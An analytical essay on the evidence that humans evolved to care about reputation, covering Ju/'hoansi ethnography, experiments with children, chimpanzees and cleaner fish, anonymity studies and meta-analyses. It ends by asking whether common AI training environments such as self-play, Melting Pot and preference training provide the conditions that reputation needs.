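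The treatment of lazy or stingy people matches the models most closely. These people attracted surprisingly little criticism. Only five complaints were about low work effort, although every camp had able people who produced far less than others. Wiessner reports that such people were still held in low regard and had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners, even when nobody complained about them.

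Two other observations fit the models less well. People with high standing attracted about twice as much criticism as average members of the camp but kept their good reputations, so a public reprimand did not simply lower a person's score. Everyone present took part in only 43 of the 128 group cases. Some held back out of loyalty to a relative they knew to be in the wrong, or so that the offender would still have enough friends to stay. In all her years there, Wiessner never saw anyone punished for holding back. Under stern judging, the assessment rule that condemns anyone who helps a cheat, the exiled hunter's visitors should have gained bad reputations too. The Ju/'hoansi seem to have been more forgiving, which was perhaps wise where neighbours are hard to replace.

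People's reputations also depend on much besides how helpful they are. The people whom the Ju/'hoansi described as "having strength" were typically skilled at mediation and persuasion, and often good hunters, gatherers, musicians or healers. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of the field, reports that a reputation for generosity brings benefits in a wide range of societies, but that the qualities people value vary between and within societies. Studies of the Tsimane of Bolivia, and of the Chabu of Ethiopia by Garfield and Hagen, found that dominance and knowledge mattered less to women's reputations than to men's. Much of the cross-cultural research on status has looked only at men, so any list of what people everywhere are known for is likely to be biased towards men.

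### Children, chimpanzees and an audience

The Ju/'hoansi know that their neighbours judge them, and some act to improve their reputations. Chimpanzees also judge one another, at least from direct experience, and choose partners who have worked well with them before. It is less clear whether chimpanzees care how others judge them.

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested this with 96 children at German day-care centres. Each child had to fill five spaces on a sheet with stickers but received only four. The missing star lay within reach, on a sheet that the experimenter said was for another child who would come later. The experimenter then left the room. Half of the children in this task were alone, and the other half had an unfamiliar child, about a year older, sitting 1.5 metres away and watching. (The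 watcher wore out the time listening to an audiobook, so that the two would not talk.)

Each group had 24 children, and each child had three trials. Children who were alone stole the star in 24 per cent of trials (about 17 thefts), and children with a watcher did so in 4 per cent (about 3). In a second task, children could keep a spare sticker or leave it for the next child. They left it in 11 per cent of trials when alone and 28 per cent when watched. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

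Fear of punishment might explain the first result. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely, because the watcher was another child rather than an adult, and because nobody punishes a five-year-old for failing to give away a sticker. But an older child can still tell a teacher, and the helping task, which is the better evidence against this explanation, produced the weaker result. The experiment shows that five-year-olds act differently depending on who can see them, but it is less decisive about why.

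The researchers then gave 14 chimpanzees a similar pair of tasks, in which pulling a rope moved a platform of food either towards a low-ranking female or out of her reach. In one condition, a high-ranking male watched. His presence made no detectable difference to how often the chimpanzees "stole" or helped. They stole in 20 per cent of trials when he was watching and 23 per cent when he was not, and helped in 34 and 36 per cent respectively.

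However, the two species did not face the same temptation. A child who stole got a sticker, but a chimpanzee who pulled the rope got nothing, because the food moved out of everyone's reach. The researchers chose this design because they expected chimpanzees to steal nearly every time if they could eat the food. The precaution was sensible, but it left the apes with little to gain from misbehaving in private and so little to give up by behaving well in public. Fourteen animals is also a small sample from which to conclude that an effect is absent.

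If the difference is real, chimpanzees may be unable to think about what others think of them, which deliberately managing a reputation seems to require. Or they may know that others are judging them and not care. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees lack both the ability and the motive.

### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, a small reef fish, makes it harder to infer a human-like mind from concern about an audience. It eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients, but prefers their protective mucus. Eating the mucus harms the client and amounts to cheating. Most clients don't eat fish, so they can't retaliate by eating the cleaner, but a client waiting its turn can watch and swim away.

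Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested both halves of this arrangement. They first put a client in the middle of a tank, with a cleaner on each side behind one-way mirrors. One cleaner looked cooperative because it was feeding off a model fish smeared with prawn, while the other mostly ignored its model. The client spent more time near the first cleaner. They repeated the experiment in a second year, using 14 clients each year, and got the same result. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* points out that the clients may simply have been avoiding a stranger that might bite, which would not require a good opinion of the other cleaner.

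The second half of the study used plastic plates in place of clients. Each plate held prawn, which cleaners like, and fish flakes, which they like less. A plate was removed as soon as the cleaner ate prawn from it, just as an offended client would leave. For 12 cleaners, eating prawn from the first plate also removed a second plate waiting nearby, which represented a bystander. For another 12, the second plate stayed. Cleaners in the first group typically ate only flakes from the first plate in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 in the second group. They had learned to avoid the prawn when eating it would also remove the second plate.

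Because plates stood in for bystanders, the cleaners could have been solving a feeding puzzle. Biologists at Lizard Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, later ran both tests with live fish in every role. Clients jolt visibly when a cleaner bites them. They jolted less when a bystander was in view, even though cleaners spent just as long working on them. Bystanders spent less time near a cleaner the more jolts its client had given in total, but the number of jolts per minute of cleaning made no detectable difference. Longer sessions contained more jolts, so the cleaners that bystanders avoided most were the ones that had done the most cleaning. This assessment rule is cruder than image scoring, but it still discouraged cheating.

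Bshary and Grutter think that the fish need only fairly simple mental processes. A client reacts to what it sees at that moment and doesn't need to remember anything. A cleaner has more than 2,000 interactions a day and immediately learns the result of each, which are excellent conditions for reinforcement learning. The behaviour also varies with the surroundings. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, report the audience effect in cleaners from reefs with many cleaners, clients and client species. Some cleaners massage a small local client, which attracts a bystander, and then bite the bystander.

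The wrasse has something very like a reputation-sensitive strategy, but an animal can learn such a strategy by trial and error, without feeling shame or caring about its reputation. So when a fish or a five-year-old behaves better in front of others, that is by itself poor evidence for the motive that claim 1 is about.

### How children come to manage a reputation

Children's development is more informative, because their behaviour changes with age and some of it is hard to describe as a response to an audience.

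Children may begin to judge others in infancy. In one experiment, six-month-olds preferred a character that had helped another to one that had hindered it, although a later replication by the ManyBabies consortium, across many laboratories, did not find the preference. Even if infants do judge others, this doesn't show that they care how others judge them. Three is the youngest age at which these studies find anything like reputation management. *Early Reputation Management* reports that children of that age were more generous after being shown images of eyes.

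Five-year-olds also manage their reputations by lying. *Being honest won't pay* describes an experiment in which children divided stickers between themselves and an anonymous child, kept most of them, and then told a peer that they had given away more than they had. Yet children begin to predict that other people will lie for the sake of their reputations only at about seven. By eight, according to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, they are more generous when their behaviour can affect whether someone picks them for a later game, and can explain such reasoning. It seems that younger children also care about their reputations but cannot say so, which led interviewers to conclude that they did not care.

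In that paper, five-year-olds who had been told they had a good reputation to keep up were less likely to cheat in a guessing game, even with nobody watching. A purely strategic child should have cheated, so perhaps these children cared about deserving their good name. They may also have thought that the adult would somehow find out, or taken the compliment as a hint about what the adult wanted. These explanations are difficult to distinguish in children that young.

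Engelmann and colleagues note that gossip probably does not become an important part of how children form reputations until they are at school, and that concern with others' opinions peaks in adolescence. Children therefore start adjusting to observers before they can take much part in the gossip that makes indirect reciprocity work, as one would expect if selection had prepared them for it. But by the age of five, children have also had several years of approval and disapproval from adults who see what they do, which could also explain why they adjust.

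### Other explanations

Several accounts of human cooperation compete with Alexander's, and some explain parts of this evidence better than his does.

Partner choice fits the cleaner fish more closely than indirect reciprocity does, because the client stays only to get good service, not to do the cleaner a favour. Bshary and Noë analyse the arrangement as a biological market, in which traders choose among partners and their choices affect who gets what. *Multiple Reputations* applies the idea to people, who compete to be chosen as friends, mates or colleagues by advertising their good qualities. Partner choice would explain why lazy Ju/'hoansi have few exchange partners and why hunting and healing count towards a good name. It also works through reputation, so if it turned out to be the main process, claim 1 could still be true even though Alexander would be wrong about the mechanism.

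Kinship and direct reciprocity are more serious rival explanations because neither requires third parties. Ju/'hoansi camps consist largely of relatives who have dealt with each other for years, and a quarter of Wiessner's cases were complaints between two people about what one owed the other. Close kin also backed each other disproportionately. Parents, children and siblings made up 19 per cent of those who joined in someone else's criticism but only 10 per cent of the people in the village. Kinship and direct reciprocity may be enough to explain everyday sharing in a camp, but they explain the other three-quarters of the cases less well, because most of the people who joined in those were distant relatives of the first critic or unrelated.

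Criticising others is risky. In 11 of 124 group cases, it harmed the critics by straining relations, halting sharing or causing the loss of a camp member. Cultural group selection may explain why people criticise anyway. In this theory, groups with norms favouring cooperation outlast or absorb groups without them, so the norms spread. It explains better than Alexander's account does why norms differ so much between societies, and why people enforce them to their own disadvantage. Wiessner found little sign that critics were trying to improve their own reputations. Adults looking for a spouse criticised least, and frequent critics became known by a word meaning an angry, sharp or biting thing. She concludes that the cases lend some support to "strong reciprocity", a willingness to reward and punish without any return, though she acknowledges that everybody gains from a peaceful camp. Group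 competition and reputation can also work together, as they do in the simulated tribes of Pacheco and colleagues.

The ecological explanation for brain size challenges Dunbar's argument more than Alexander's. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, after allowing for body size and ancestry, while several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, possibly because finding ripe fruit takes a good memory and fruit supplies the energy a larger brain needs. This weakens the argument that social life enlarged primate brains in general. But diet does not explain why a child puts back a sticker, and selection could still have changed what people care about, since a new motive need not require a much larger brain.

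### From present behaviour to past selection

Even if all these observations are sound, and people everywhere talk about each other, criticise offenders and behave better when watched, it doesn't follow that selection for good reputations made them that way. Nearly every adult in a rich country can read quickly and without effort, but nobody thinks this is because our ancestors who read well left more children. Reading uses eyesight and language, which evolved for other reasons. People might similarly learn to care about reputation because they are intelligent, use language and grow up among others like them.

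Szala and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming that what people find worth talking about today reflects the problems that mattered most in the evolutionary past. This is a reasonable guess, but counting conversations cannot confirm it, because people would talk about their neighbours just as much if they had learned that it was useful.

Studying living foragers tells us only part of how reputation worked among early humans. The Ju/'hoansi show how it can work in a small group without courts or police, and early human groups may have resembled theirs in that respect. But the Ju/'hoansi are a modern people with their own history. They had been in regular contact with herders since at least the 1930s, and some of the people Wiessner recorded in the 1990s were complaining about corruption in a farmers' cooperative.

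The comparison with chimpanzees is more informative about the past, since a trait found in every human society but in no other ape probably arose after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. It would not show why the trait arose, because language, shared childcare and cooperative hunting also set humans apart, and any of them could have produced a concern for reputation as a side effect. The apes in Leipzig also grew up without years of praise and scolding for how they treated others, so they differ from humans in upbringing as well as ancestry.

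Comparing human societies might help to separate learning from inheritance. A trait that appeared at the same age under very different kinds of upbringing would be harder to explain by learning alone. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, reports that the mental skills behind reputation management emerge at different stages of childhood and that societies differ in how much these skills show up in cooperation. These findings leave plenty of room for learning but don't rule out an inherited readiness to learn to manage a reputation. In practice, no experiment will settle the question, because it would require raising children whom nobody watches, praises or blames.

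## Experiments with people who are identified or anonymous

Experimenters can identify players in one round of a game and make them anonymous in the next. If people help less when nobody can connect them with their choices, they were helping partly for the sake of their reputation. Researchers disagree about why people still help when they are anonymous.

### Donation games and common pots

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an early test that Milinski and Wedekind published in 2000. Eighty Swiss students, in eight groups of ten, played a donation game under pseudonyms. Each was a donor six times and a recipient six times, and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. The donor saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor, then decided whether to give up 2 francs so that the recipient would gain 4. In seven of the eight groups,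 recipients who got money had better records of helping, on average, than those who got nothing. So people reward a good record, but the experiment couldn't show why, because every donor was also building a record of their own.

Milinski and other colleagues then tested which assessment rule people use. In each of 23 groups, they included a player secretly instructed to refuse everybody. A standing rule would excuse donors who refused this player, but image scoring would not. The other players withheld help from these donors almost as often as image scoring predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often.

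This is hard to reconcile with the models, in which image scoring breaks down. Milinski suggests that people use the cruder rule because it works better when information is missing. To judge whether Ben's last refusal was justified, you need to know whom he refused, whom that person had refused before, and so on. But if Ben has helped fifteen times more often than he has refused, his record is good even if you missed a few of his choices. The evidence is mixed, however, and *Helping in humans and other animals* cites more recent work in which people did consider the context of an act.

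In a public goods game, players decide whether to put money into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all players. If three of four players put in €1 each, those three gain 50 cents each and the fourth gains €1.50. Contributions usually start fairly high and then fall.

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had groups of six alternate between public goods rounds and donation rounds. Players kept the same pseudonym throughout, so when they decided whom to help, they knew who had given nothing to the pot. They helped contributors more, and contributions stayed near their starting level rather than falling. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds remained, and contributions in those groups collapsed.

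A later experiment by Semmann and colleagues gave each player two pseudonyms. One appeared in both the public goods game and the helping game. The other appeared only in some of the public goods rounds, so contributions under that name could not affect whether the player received help. In 20 groups of six, the same players contributed much more under the name used in both games.

### Gossip and exclusion

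In these games the computer shows everyone an accurate record, whereas people outside the laboratory often depend on what others tell them. Sommerfeld and colleagues compared gossip with direct observation in 2007, using 14 groups of nine students. Gossip strongly influenced whether donors helped, so it can substitute for direct observation. It influenced them even when they could also see the recipient's actual record.

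In 2014 Feinberg and colleagues combined gossip with exclusion in a public goods game with 216 people. Players changed groups between rounds and could send a note about a former partner to that partner's next group, which could vote to exclude them. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* reports that group earnings fell at first, then recovered by the end of the game.

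*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with fines over four rounds of a public goods game. The option to write notes to people's future partners raised both contributions and individual earnings. The option to pay to reduce another player's earnings had no overall effect on contributions and lowered individual earnings. These results probably overstate the benefits of gossip a little. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* notes that earlier studies compared gossip with having no reputations at all, and in its own experiment gossip mostly lowered cooperation.

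### Sign-up sheets in California

The best-known field trial, by Yoeli and colleagues, appears in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014). A Californian electricity company wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioning when demand was high, which helps prevent blackouts. The researchers delivered leaflets to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. On some sheets, residents signed up with their name and unit number, and on others with only a code that neighbours couldn't trace. The residents did not know they were in an experiment.

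| Residents | Signed up, code only | Signed up, name shown |
|---|---|---|
| All who got the standard leaflet (1,408) | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses or individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Leaflet without appeals to the public good (1,005) | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Showing names nearly tripled participation. The company's usual $25 payment raised it by about one percentage point, and the researchers estimate that it would have taken a payment of $174 to match the effect of showing names. As they had predicted, the effect was largest among owners and people in apartment buildings, who are more likely to meet their neighbours again. More than nine in ten residents did not sign up even when their names would show.

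The researchers expected names to matter less when the leaflet did not describe the programme as a public good (last row of the table). The gap did shrink, although the evidence for that difference was weak. It shrank because twice as many people signed up anonymously, while the sign-up rate among people whose names showed hardly changed. If the public-good wording worked by making people fear their neighbours' disapproval, one would expect leaving it out to lower sign-ups among people whose names showed and to have little effect on anonymous sign-ups.

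*Helping in humans and other animals* argues that a key field study of indirect reciprocity shows only that people care about their reputations. The same objection applies to this trial, because it did not record whether anyone was kinder to the neighbours who signed up. van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, provide some of the missing evidence. They created profiles on a website where members do each other free favours, varied only each profile's history of helping, and sent requests to members. Members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a history of helping.

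### The average effect

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people. They found a small but real average correlation of 0.141 between being observable and behaving generously or cooperatively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If about half of people help overall, this corresponds to roughly 43 per cent helping in private and 57 per cent in public.

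The effect in the well-known sign-up sheet experiment was also small. The sign-up rate rose from 3.0 per cent when people were anonymous to 8.8 per cent when they were identified, which is a correlation of about 0.12 if about equal numbers of residents saw each kind of sheet. "Nearly tripled" sounds much larger because so few people signed up anonymously.

The effect of being observed also varies a lot between settings. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Bradley and colleagues estimate, being observed makes people less generous in about one setting in five. The effect was larger when others could respond to a choice later in the experiment (0.248, against 0.119 when they could not), in repeated games (0.269, against 0.106 in single ones), and in laboratories (0.170, against 0.077 outside them). When the researchers considered the main differences together, only repetition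 still predicted a larger effect. They left out several well-known experiments on indirect reciprocity because those had no control group, so the average of 0.141 measures the effect of being observed in general, not of the full system in which donors consult records.

Some careful studies, such as *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), found no support for an effect of being observed. In that study, people chose repeatedly between shortening their own laboratory session and saving electricity, with or without real observers. Lange and colleagues had published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a finding.

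The effect also depends on how onlookers use the information. Yoeli and colleagues describe an American experiment that linked a public goods game to two-person games, so that players could act on what they had seen. Contributions were high. The same design did not produce high contributions among Romanian students, because they did not penalise people who had contributed nothing.

### Pictures of eyes

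In 2005 Haley and Fessler reported that people were more generous in an anonymous money game when stylised eyes appeared on the computer screen. Nettle et al. (2013) point out that the images had this effect even though they were crude and participants had been told they were anonymous. Other researchers found that people paid more into a cafeteria's honesty box when it had a photograph of eyes on it. Milinski took such results as evidence of an unconscious, hard-wired reaction. If he is right, the results would matter for claim 1, because a person who responds to a picture of eyes is not calculating who will help later.

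The effect has been difficult to reproduce. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, reports two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 people) and one of whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 people). Neither showed a significant effect. In an article for the psychologists' society SPSP, Northover lists the conditions under which various studies had found one: in men but not women, only when people saw the eyes briefly, only when few others were around, or only when many were. Few of these findings have been repeated, and one would expect a list like this if researchers were searching noisy data for an effect.

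Later reviews that covered more kinds of behaviour were more favourable. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found that eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent across 15 experiments with 2,035 people. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 216 effects and found a small overall effect, enough to raise the share of people who do the right thing from 50 to about 56 per cent. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle argues that the null result on generosity doesn't apply to field settings like those he has studied, which that analysis left out. He accepts that the effect is more fragile in the laboratory games where it was first found.

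The evidence is too weak to show that people have a hard-wired response to being watched, though pictures of eyes may slightly reduce littering and theft. Even a reliable effect would not show what people do when they feel sure that nobody is looking.

### Help that nobody will hear about

Claim 3 holds that agents without reputational pressure lack the traits that such pressure produces, so it matters whether people care about reputation or merely follow a strategy that responds to it. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Eighty students in Zurich, in groups of 16, played 80 rounds of a donation game with random partners. Helping took 6 points from the donor and gave the recipient 15. Each player had 40 rounds in which future donors would see the player's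 last five choices as donor, and 40 in which those choices were private. Players knew which rounds were which.

Donors whose choices were public helped 74 per cent of recipients with a public record and 69 per cent of those without one. When choices were private, donors helped 37 and 32 per cent, respectively. The increase from 37 to 74 per cent corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.4, far above Bradley and colleagues' average, perhaps because a good record directly increased what players earned.

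Many students managed their records closely. Given how donors behaved, the most profitable record was four helpful acts out of five. Four was also the most common public record, while the most common private record was zero. Students became more likely to help when their public record fell below four and less likely when it rose above four.

Yet private donors still helped about a third of the time, and they were more likely to help recipients who had helped others. Helping declined only in the last two rounds, and then mainly among donors whose choices were public, which suggests that the private donors were not helping for strategic reasons. The averages also combine very different people:

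- 20 of the 80 never helped in private but did so several times in public.
- Another 23 helped at least twice as often in public as in private.
- About 16 showed no general tendency to help more in public.

A quarter of these students behaved as if they had only the strategy, and most of the rest seem to have had both the strategy and something else. So experiments like this don't reveal a single human trait that a machine either has or lacks.

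The strategists, who responded strongly to having a public record but ignored other people's records, earned 1.23 times the average. Players who rewarded good records and hardly changed their behaviour in private earned 0.69 times the average. If earnings determined who left offspring, the first type would soon replace the second, as Leimar and Hammerstein had argued about image scoring. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that a standing rule might protect the more principled players, but players in their experiment lacked the information such a rule requires.

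In *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (2011), Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues kept the audience but removed the financial consequences of reputation. They told some groups of six that the two least generous players would be exposed to the others after ten rounds of a public goods game, and told other groups that the two most generous would be honoured. Either announcement raised contributions by about 50 per cent. This looks more like a concern for one's good name, but the players could have been thinking of what might happen when they met afterwards.

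The same doubt applies to a surprising finding by Bradley and colleagues. Observers who took no part in the game had a larger effect (0.352) than fellow players (0.154), even though usually only fellow players can reciprocate. Some of these observers stood directly behind the participants, who may simply have been uncomfortable or may have wondered whether they would see the observers again.

### Why anonymous people give

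It is puzzling that people help in private, and also that they give money away in a dictator game. In this game, the experimenter gives one person some money and lets her share it with an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing in return. Many people share some of it even when the game is what economists call "one-shot", meaning that they play only once and nothing can follow from it.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that we should expect this from people whose ancestors could never be sure that an encounter was one-shot. Suppose helping takes 1 from you and gives your partner 3, and your partner helps first and then copies whatever you did last. If you help too, you earn 2 in a single round, or 20 over ten rounds. If you always refuse, you earn 3 either way, because your partner stops helping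 after the first round. Now suppose the evidence suggests that you will never meet again, but there is a 16 per cent chance that you will play ten rounds. Helping then earns 4.88 on average, while refusing earns 3. Helping earns more on average as long as the chance of playing ten rounds exceeds one in eighteen, though this threshold is somewhat higher if your partner might not cooperate.

Their simulations had 500 agents, who met in pairs and reproduced according to their payoffs for 10,000 generations. Half the encounters were one-shot and the rest were repeated. Each agent judged which kind it was in as well as possible from an unreliable clue. The first generation almost never cooperated after concluding that an encounter was one-shot, which is the textbook strategy. With the payoffs above and a 16 per cent error rate, their descendants cooperated in 87 per cent of such cases if repeated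 encounters lasted five rounds on average, and in 96 per cent if they lasted ten.

In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues fixed the motive and let the belief evolve. These agents always refused to cooperate if they believed an encounter was one-shot, but they evolved to require very strong evidence before believing it. They ended up cooperating in about 60 per cent of encounters that really were one-shot.

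The two populations behave similarly for different reasons. Agents in the first believe they will get nothing back and cooperate anyway, which is close to a concern. Agents in the second cooperate only when they expect to benefit, but they are slow to believe that they won't. Selection for the benefits of repeated dealings could have produced either. None of these agents has a reputation, because third parties never learn what they did, but Delton and colleagues expect reputation would strengthen the effect. They also think the same reasoning applies to people who are unsure whether anyone is watching.

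Critics object that an agent that starts by refusing to cooperate in these simulations must keep refusing for the rest of the relationship, so it loses a lot if it wrongly guesses that the two won't meet again. A real person could refuse a stranger once and start cooperating if he turned up again, and would lose much less if the stranger was forgiving. Zefferman (2013) argues that direct reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation. Zimmermann and Efferson add that the behavior evolving in such models is consistent with unbiased, rational choice, so one-shot reciprocity need not reflect a special bias inherited from a world of repeated meetings. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that the basic reasoning is sound. If you meet a man at an airport, you will probably never see him again, but treating him badly risks a lot to gain a little.

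Defenders of strong reciprocity, including the economist Ernst Fehr, think that people give because they value fairness and other people's welfare, and that competition between groups may have favoured such people. On this view, people who give anonymously are not making a mistake. The Zurich students fit this account quite well, since they clearly understood the difference between public and private choices and many still helped in private. But a tendency to hedge against uncertainty would also make people less generous in private without stopping them altogether. *Super-additive cooperation* combines repeated interaction with group competition, arguing that neither reliably produces one-shot cooperation by itself when players can choose how much to help.

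David Rand and colleagues proposed that people cooperate out of habit in laboratory games, where it doesn't benefit them, because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, where reputations matter. If so, people who have to decide quickly should cooperate more than people who have time to think. Rand's group reported this result in 2012, but in 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found that contributions were 0.37 percentage points lower under time pressure. The same analysis of the original data had found them 8.6 points higher.

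About two-thirds of the people under time pressure in the replication answered too late. Excluding everyone who broke the time limits gives a gap of about 10 points in the expected direction, but people who decide quickly may already be more cooperative. The failed replication is stronger evidence against the prediction about speed than against the idea that habits carry over. Wu and colleagues found that people who had been able to gossip in the public goods game were more trusting and trustworthy in the next game, which is consistent with habits carrying over.

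Further experiments could partly separate these accounts. If people give because they doubt that they are anonymous, they should give less as the anonymity becomes more convincing. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite some evidence of this from a dictator game in which people gave significantly less when even the experimenter could not trace their choices. If people give out of habit, private giving should decline with practice. Private helping in Zurich didn't decline over 40 rounds, but that is little practice compared with a lifetime of being known to one's neighbours. If people have a social preference, their giving should depend on how much the recipient gains or deserves, even when they are certain that nobody will find out.

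Passing that last test would not show how the preference arose. Members of Delton and colleagues' first population have a motive to cooperate that does not depend on expecting a return, although it evolved only because cooperation often brought one. Delton and colleagues wrote in a reply to critics that a psychology that is generous without anticipating payoffs is "anything but Machiavellian". They and the defenders of strong reciprocity could therefore agree that some people sincerely want to help a stranger in secret, and still disagree about whether that desire evolved through repeated dealings or competition between groups.

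## What common AI training environments contain and leave out

The people in these experiments had spent their lives among others who knew and remembered them, which may be why some of them helped even in secret. Claim 2 is that most AI agents learn without anything comparable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes deployed agents as having "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them". We can check whether this is also true of their training by looking at what the environments contain.

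### Four meanings of "episodic and anonymous"

It is tempting to say that AI agents lack reputations because their training is "episodic and anonymous". That phrase can refer to four different things:

- The environment resets between episodes, and the learner gets no credit or blame for what happens afterwards.
- Agents cannot recognise one another within an episode.
- The agent plays against copies of itself, which share its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts).
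- The payoffs leave no room for cooperation.

Geng and colleagues derived a condition that helps show which of these matter. They studied reinforcement learners in a donation game where a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. If players refuse anyone with a bad reputation, helping everyone else is stable under learning only when γq > c/b. This is the condition q > c/b from the evolutionary models with the discount factor γ added. With b = 5 and c = 1, γq must exceed 0.2.

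Resetting the environment after a single encounter removes the incentive to help, because later encounters don't affect the agent's return. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0. Resetting after many encounters leaves most of the incentive in place, because a bad reputation can still hurt an agent before the episode ends. But if agents know how long the episode will last, they have no reason to help in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Researchers can avoid this by making the ending unpredictable. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) ended episodes with probability 0.1 at each step, which is equivalent to an endless game with γ = 0.9. If donors in such a game know half of all reputations, γq is 0.45 and helping benefits the donor.

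If agents can't recognise one another, q is 0 and helping doesn't benefit the helper, however long the episode lasts. Helping can still benefit the helper if conduct leaves a visible mark on an agent, because observers can respond to the mark without knowing who the agent is.

The condition does not depend on whether agents share weights. In ordinary self-play, the algorithm credits each copy with its own reward, so one copy can still gain by cheating another. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* found that reputation norms and cooperation emerged together in self-play. But copies tend to act alike. If all of them cheat, none meets a partner with a good reputation, so none can learn that such partners are worth helping. Baker found that agents became much better at tracking reputations when they also trained against earlier versions of themselves.

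In a two-player zero-sum game, helping your opponent lowers your reward by exactly as much as it raises theirs, so c/b is 1. Neither γ nor q can exceed 1, so their product can't exceed c/b, and no reputation system could make helping worthwhile. Teams that share all their rewards equally have no use for reputation either, because helping a team-mate leaves the helper no worse off on balance, so nobody is tempted to refuse.

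### Seven kinds of training

The table compares seven kinds of training with the five conditions that reputation needs. Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind built to test social behaviour.

| Training | Recognisable agents | Observers | Transmission | Future encounters | Consequences of a bad name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go, Dota and StarCraft | One opposing side | The opposing side | No third parties | Until the game ends | None, since opponents never help |
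| Melting Pot | Depends on the game | Players nearby | Mostly by sight | Yes, within long episodes | Whatever the other agents learn |
| Diplomacy | Yes, for the whole game | Everyone sees the moves | Private talk | Until the game ends | Lost allies |
| Preference training on single responses | No | A rater, or a model of one | None | None | None beyond the rating itself |
| Checkable tasks | No other agents | A program that checks answers | None | None | None |
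| Two-player language games | One other player | The other player | No third parties | Until the game ends | None if the game is zero-sum |
| Hidden-role language games | Yes, for the whole game | All players | Open discussion | Until the game ends | Distrust and hostile votes |

Self-play became famous through games in the first row. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) prints whole games between AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish, with results such as 1–0 that leave the players nothing to share. Teams play Dota, but team-mates win or lose together. Self-play on these games also teaches narrow lessons. *Learning to Play* notes that an AlphaZero network trained on chess can't play Go well, so there is little reason to expect this training to teach an agent to treat people well or badly.

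StarCraft shows that varied, observant opponents make no difference if the payoffs don't reward cooperation. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaStar trained in a league of agents with different, constantly changing strategies, rather than only against copies of itself. DeepMind (2019) entered it on the game's public server, where it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. It played secretly through three accounts. Scientific American reports that some players noticed all three had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recognising AlphaStar might have helped these players prepare for it, but they had no reason to help it.

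### Games with mixed motives

Melting Pot comes much closer to the villager's situation. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios, most of which mix cooperation with competition. They call AI research that ignores interaction between agents "solipsistic", and list reciprocity and concern for reputation among the means humans use to cooperate.

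One of the games, Allelopathic Harvest, has something like public reputations. Sixteen players grow red, green and blue berries, which ripen faster when most of the bushes are the same colour. Each player would rather the others did the planting. A player turns the colour of the berry it plants and may turn white again when it eats one, so others can often see what it did last. Players can also zap one another. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark, which fades if no other zap follows within 50 steps. A second zap before the mark fades takes 10 points from the target. The mark works like a short-lived bad reputation, although other players can tell from it only that somebody zapped the player, not whether the player deserved it.

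Episodes of this game last 2,000 steps, but Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards that far ahead. If helping reduces an agent's reward by 1 now and increases it by 5 later, the increase must come within about 160 steps to outweigh the loss. A reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its full value. An agent could therefore lose reward because of its bad reputation within the same episode and still learn nothing from the loss.

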